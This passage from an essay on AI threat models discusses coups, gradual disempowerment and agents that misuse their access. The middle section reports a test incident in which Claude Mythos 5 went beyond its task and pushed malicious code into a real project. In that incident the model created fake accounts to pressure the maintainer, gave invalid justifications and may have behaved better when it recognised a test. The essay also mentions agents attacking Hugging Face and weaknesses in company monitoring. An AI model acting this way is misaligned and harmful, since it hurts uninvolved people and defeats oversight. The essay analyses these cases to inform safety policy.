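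This threat model doesn't assume that intelligence falls on a single scale or that AI can make discoveries by thought alone, since existing weapons and ordinary administration could be enough. Only the route through exclusive access requires a technical lead, which could come from a few secret insights or superior computing power. A president with loyal AI might have no technical lead over other countries.

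Coups also take physical force, which software alone can't supply. Until robots or drones can do most of what soldiers do, conspirators will still need people who might refuse. Other officials could also use AI to uncover the plot. These objections make the threat less immediate, especially on the first route, but they don't show that the threat model relies on an unstated assumption about genius.

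Grace and Young describe a related argument that people who agree about politics today might choose very different futures if they had unlimited power, and some of those futures would horrify everyone else. They reply that this argument applies to anything that gives people more power. That is true, but most technologies need a large workforce to use them on the scale of a country, and AI might not.

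### Agents that misuse their access

In the fifth model, companies give AI agents access to computers, accounts and code, as they already do, because agents can do more with it. An agent then uses this access in ways nobody authorised, and its supervisors fail to stop it in time. The severity of the harm depends on what the agent can access and what else it can obtain through that access.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is unusually direct evidence for this threat model. In July 2026, the institute was testing how well AI agents could break into computers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of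 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately uses permissive conditions to find out what models can do. Its security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

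The maintainer's authority to accept code is a small granted power, which the model tried to exploit through deception. The testers had given it internet access, so it didn't need to be clever to get that. Nothing in the incident required more ability than the best human hacker has, so the table lists this threat model as needing none of the four assumptions for serious harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why the model acted as it did. It often gave invalid justifications for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

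The replays make it hard to believe that the model attacked because it sincerely mistook real people for simulated ones. UK AISI found that the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much better they would behave outside a test.

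Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It had previously explained some incidents differently. Mowshowitz reports the criticism that Anthropic wrote to Congress about cases in which Claude hacked outsiders, blamed misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. Both explanations can be true, since a badly configured test can give a model the opportunity to misbehave, and its training can explain why it takes that opportunity.

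The incident is much weaker evidence of a wish for power. The model was pursuing a task its testers had set, though by means they hadn't approved, and nothing suggests a long-term plan. It does support a more modest premise, that a capable agent may ignore the limits of its task and hurt people who have nothing to do with it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) mentions another case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benton suspects that Anthropic has avoided anything as serious partly through luck.

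Such an agent would need to do far more than it did in July to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that this is unlikely. It combines eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably don't have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment.

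Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

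The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same. If they are right, the main protection is that models are not yet capable enough, and companies are working to make them more capable. An agent could become dangerous through better hacking and planning alone. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to turn those abilities and its initial access into much more power, so this part of the threat model still depends on the weaker form of the assumption about power.

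### The normal-technology answer

In every threat model except the first, AI systems can do harm largely through power that people grant them. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology therefore applies especially well to these models. If people decide what AI systems are connected to, they can also limit the danger by changing those decisions, however capable the systems are.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer the threat from many copies by arguing that organisations take years or decades to change how they work. Having the computers to run hundreds of millions of AI workers wouldn't be enough to give those workers control of factories and armies. The copies would need property, contracts and customers, and people would have time to learn from smaller failures. This is a strong answer to a takeover within months of the first human-level system, but it is weaker over several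 decades, since Karnofsky expected people to put AI throughout the economy themselves for profit.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that gradual harms are possible. They count growing inequality and concentrated power among the risks of a normal technology, and they propose political remedies, like those used to address the harms of industrialisation. Factory workers eventually won shorter hours and safer conditions, partly because they could strike. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, people whose work nobody needs will no longer be able to apply that pressure. The comparison with industrialisation therefore assumes that people's work will remain necessary, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

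One proposal for preventing coups is to spread AI widely rather than restrict it to a few trusted organisations, because restriction creates the concentration of power that a coup requires. Davidson and his colleagues also want more than one body to have access to the most capable systems. But wide access makes it easier for small groups to misuse AI for other purposes, such as developing weapons, and it does little to stop a head of state who already commands the army. Laws that keep humans in the chain of command seem more useful against that threat.

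The normal-technology answer to agents that misuse access is ordinary computer security. A company can give each agent only the access its task requires, record what it does, and require a person's approval for anything hard to undo. The incident in July partly supports this answer. AISI had given its agents open internet access, and it has since improved its monitoring and the barriers around its tests. If those barriers had been there from the start, the same model would probably have done much less.

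Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to try AI in low-risk settings before trusting it with more. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model's answers about harm can be a poor guide to what it does, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. A good record in low-risk work is therefore weaker evidence that a model can be trusted with more than the same record would be for a new factory machine.

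People also have to follow the precautions. The Argument observes that people already copy large amounts of AI output and run it unsupervised on their own computers. A company that checks an agent's every action loses much of the time it hoped to save. Before electrical safety standards became common, people wired buildings badly even though the dangers were known. Fires and insurers' demands helped change this. The same process could make AI agents safer if their early failures are small enough to learn from.
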